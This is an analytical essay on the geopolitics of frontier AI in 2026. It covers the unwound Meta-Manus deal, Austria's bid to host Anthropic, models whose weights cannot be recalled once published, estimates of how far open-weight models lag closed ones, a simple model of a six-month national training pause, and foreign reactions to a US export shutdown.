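Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, tried to change its home country in 2025. It had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, but that summer it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta announced in December that it was buying Manus.

China's planning agency blocked Meta's purchase of Manus in April 2026 and told the parties to undo it. Officials had noted that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology (Gordon, *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). By April, Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team and investors had received their money, so it wasn't clear how to reverse the deal. But in August, Manus said it would become independent again and delete some data that users had created since the sale (*AI startup Manus to go independent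 again as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026).

China could do this partly because it had reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country. Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, so it had a reason to obey. The United States could threaten a company's American business in the same way, but it has no general power to keep executives in the country while officials review a sale.

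Gordon suggests that Chinese founders may now set up abroad from the start. A host country that makes it hard for companies to leave may therefore keep its existing ones but lose some future ones.

### Austria's invitation to Anthropic

The most prominent proposal to move an American developer came from Austria, about two weeks after the June shutdown. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to the European Commission proposing "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered legal certainty, market access and capital. According to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026), he did not say how this could be done and accepted that people would doubt it was possible.

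Opening a European subsidiary or running Fable 5 in a European data centre would not have freed Anthropic from the June order, which covered every destination in the world. To escape such orders, Anthropic would have to move its whole operation, and Europe would have to supply the gigawatts of computing that the company has already arranged at home. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public as a Delaware company, so it evidently had no immediate plan to leave.

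A European stake in Anthropic or a large research office in Europe would be more realistic. Either would give Europe some influence over the company without guaranteeing access to its models.

### Models nobody can recall

A government can make a developer withdraw a model only while the developer controls every copy. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published the weights of a model called Kimi K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. One server with eight high-memory chips could run the model. Officials could make websites remove the files and punish businesses that kept using them, but they couldn't find every copy.

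The developer therefore has to deal with dangerous abilities before it releases a model's weights. Moonshot did some of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. Maier reports that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before release. This is better than releasing the model unchanged, but someone with enough computing power and suitable examples might train the ability back in.

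A foreign intelligence service that stole a model would probably keep the weights to itself, so one organisation would gain the model rather than the whole world. The theft matters less over time, because other developers eventually publish something as good. Until then, the thief could use the model to attack networks or improve its own models.

### How far ahead the closed models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the American lead in days. He takes a model with published weights and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

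The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day each day since. Moonshot had offered the model through its API since 23 October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), so the lag was only 52 days at that point.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure may be more reliable, because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. But on another index that Willison cites, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in October. None of these comparisons includes models that companies have built but not released.

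This limits what a host country gains by withholding a model. Ergo matched the general level of Fable 5 when Amazon published its weights on 1 December. Even if the June order had stayed in force, anyone could have downloaded a model of roughly that level within six months. (The index measures general ability, so Ergo may be better or worse than Fable 5 at hacking.)

### A six-month pause in one country

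Suppose the United States stops all frontier training for six months while other countries carry on. Measure capability in months of progress at the normal pace. If *L* is the American lead at the start, *P* is the length of the pause and *r* is the rivals' pace as a share of normal, then:

lead after the pause = *L* − *r* × *P*

If American companies have a three-month lead and halt for six months while their rivals continue at full pace, the rivals catch up after three months and are three months ahead when the American companies resume (3 − 6 = −3). If the rivals slow to half their normal pace, the two sides are level when the halt ends.

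| Rivals' pace during the pause | Lead of 3 months at the start | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 months behind | 2 months behind | 3 months ahead |
| Half | Level | 1 month ahead | 6 months ahead |
| A quarter | 1.5 months ahead | 2.5 months ahead | 7.5 months ahead |
| They pause too | 3 months ahead | 4 months ahead | 9 months ahead |

The estimates of the US lead in the columns matter as much as the rows. The United States could expect to keep its lead through a six-month pause if the private benchmarks are right, but if Raschka's figure is right, rivals would also have to slow down by more than half.

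Foreign rivals might slow down if they depend on American models, for example by training their own models on Claude's answers. But a pause in training would not take existing models off the market, so rivals could keep learning from them until they caught up. If they caught up after three months at full pace and then advanced at half pace for three more, they would finish 1.5 months ahead. The United States could slow them sooner by also cutting off foreign access, but that would repeat the June shutdown for every foreign customer. Outsiders can't easily tell how much rivals depend on American models, because developers have little reason to admit it.

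American companies might also have unreleased models that are better than their public ones, as OpenAI did before it released GPT-5.6. If the pause covered only training, companies could release these models during it and appear to be still advancing. Their rivals may have unreleased models too.

The same formula gives the longest pause a country can take while keeping a given lead. If the United States wanted to keep at least one month of a three-month lead, it could pause for two months if its rivals continued at full pace, or four if they continued at half pace. That might be long enough to investigate one dangerous model, but a pause that had to last until a new government department was ready would be much riskier.

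The calculation doesn't consider what a country could do with the lead. A three-month deficit would matter most if the leading country could turn it into a lasting military or research advantage. It would matter less if the main danger is a model that nobody can control, because the leading country would face that danger first. If the rivals publish their models' weights, American companies can also study and use those models, which would help them catch up.

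### What the US and China said about guardrails

A joint pause would leave the lead unchanged, so China's position matters. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

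US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. More concretely, the United States had announced in September a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

Neither government promised to slow down, but Chinese officials may be more open to limits than many Americans assume. That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints.

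A joint pause could be worthwhile even without perfect compliance. If Chinese developers secretly continued at 30% of their normal pace for six months, a three-month American lead would shrink to 1.2 months. If China stopped two months after the United States did, the same lead would shrink to one month. But American officials would need inspections of Chinese data centres, or very good intelligence about them, to tell 30% from 100%.

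### Foreign reactions to the June shutdown

European politicians took the loss of Fable 5 as proof that they depended too heavily on the United States. The European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners and called the episode another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). In France, right-wing politician Jordan Bardella urged support for Mistral, while left-wing politician Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S."

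Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that Washington aimed a "kill switch" at Europe. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, and export controls were the strongest law they could use immediately. He adds that European banks and hospitals would be less secure if they gave up one of the best tools for finding flaws in their software. He is probably right about the motive, but a hospital that loses its software overnight is harmed whatever the motive. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, concludes that access to AI is now a "foreign policy lever" that Washington can use alone.

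Competitors noticed the opportunity. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, list three releases that followed the order:

- The Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders.
- Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later.
- Sakana, a Japanese developer, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

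Graylin and Rosenwasser call these releases responses to American policy. The advertising may have been, but large models take time to train, so the work must have begun earlier. Europe's move towards domestic AI also began before the shutdown. At the beginning of June, the Commission proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies.

### Do controls drive customers away?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that controls push foreigners towards Chinese models. Their most striking figure comes from OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers switch between models. Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have other causes, such as low prices, because Washington first restricted a model in this way in June. OpenRouter's users are also unusually willing to switch.

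Past export controls give the argument more support. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict rules encouraged foreign alternatives in night vision, satellites and encryption. After Congress put commercial satellites under arms export rules in 1999, a European manufacturer began selling satellites without American parts, much as Sakana now advertises a model as free of American risk. Reinsch thinks loose controls also fail, because they let technology leak to China and Russia, and he sees no clearly better choice than innovating faster.

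Buyers may also accept a worse product to gain independence. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed some exports, even though the H200 was better than the Chinese chips they could get. European companies could similarly run a Chinese model on their own machines. The Decoder objects that this would replace one dependency with another. The companies would depend on China for future versions, but nobody in Beijing could switch off a copy they had already downloaded.

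Anthropic stayed and accepted Commerce's conditions, and Austria wanted to attract Anthropic, not replace it, which suggests that a leading host can still set terms. A bank that defends its network against the newest attacks may accept identity checks or a waiting period to get the best model three months early. A company that uses AI to summarise meetings gains little from early access and has much less reason to risk another shutdown. The United States can therefore probably impose stable, published conditions on its most capable models without losing the customers who need them most, but each sudden withdrawal gives other customers a reason to leave.
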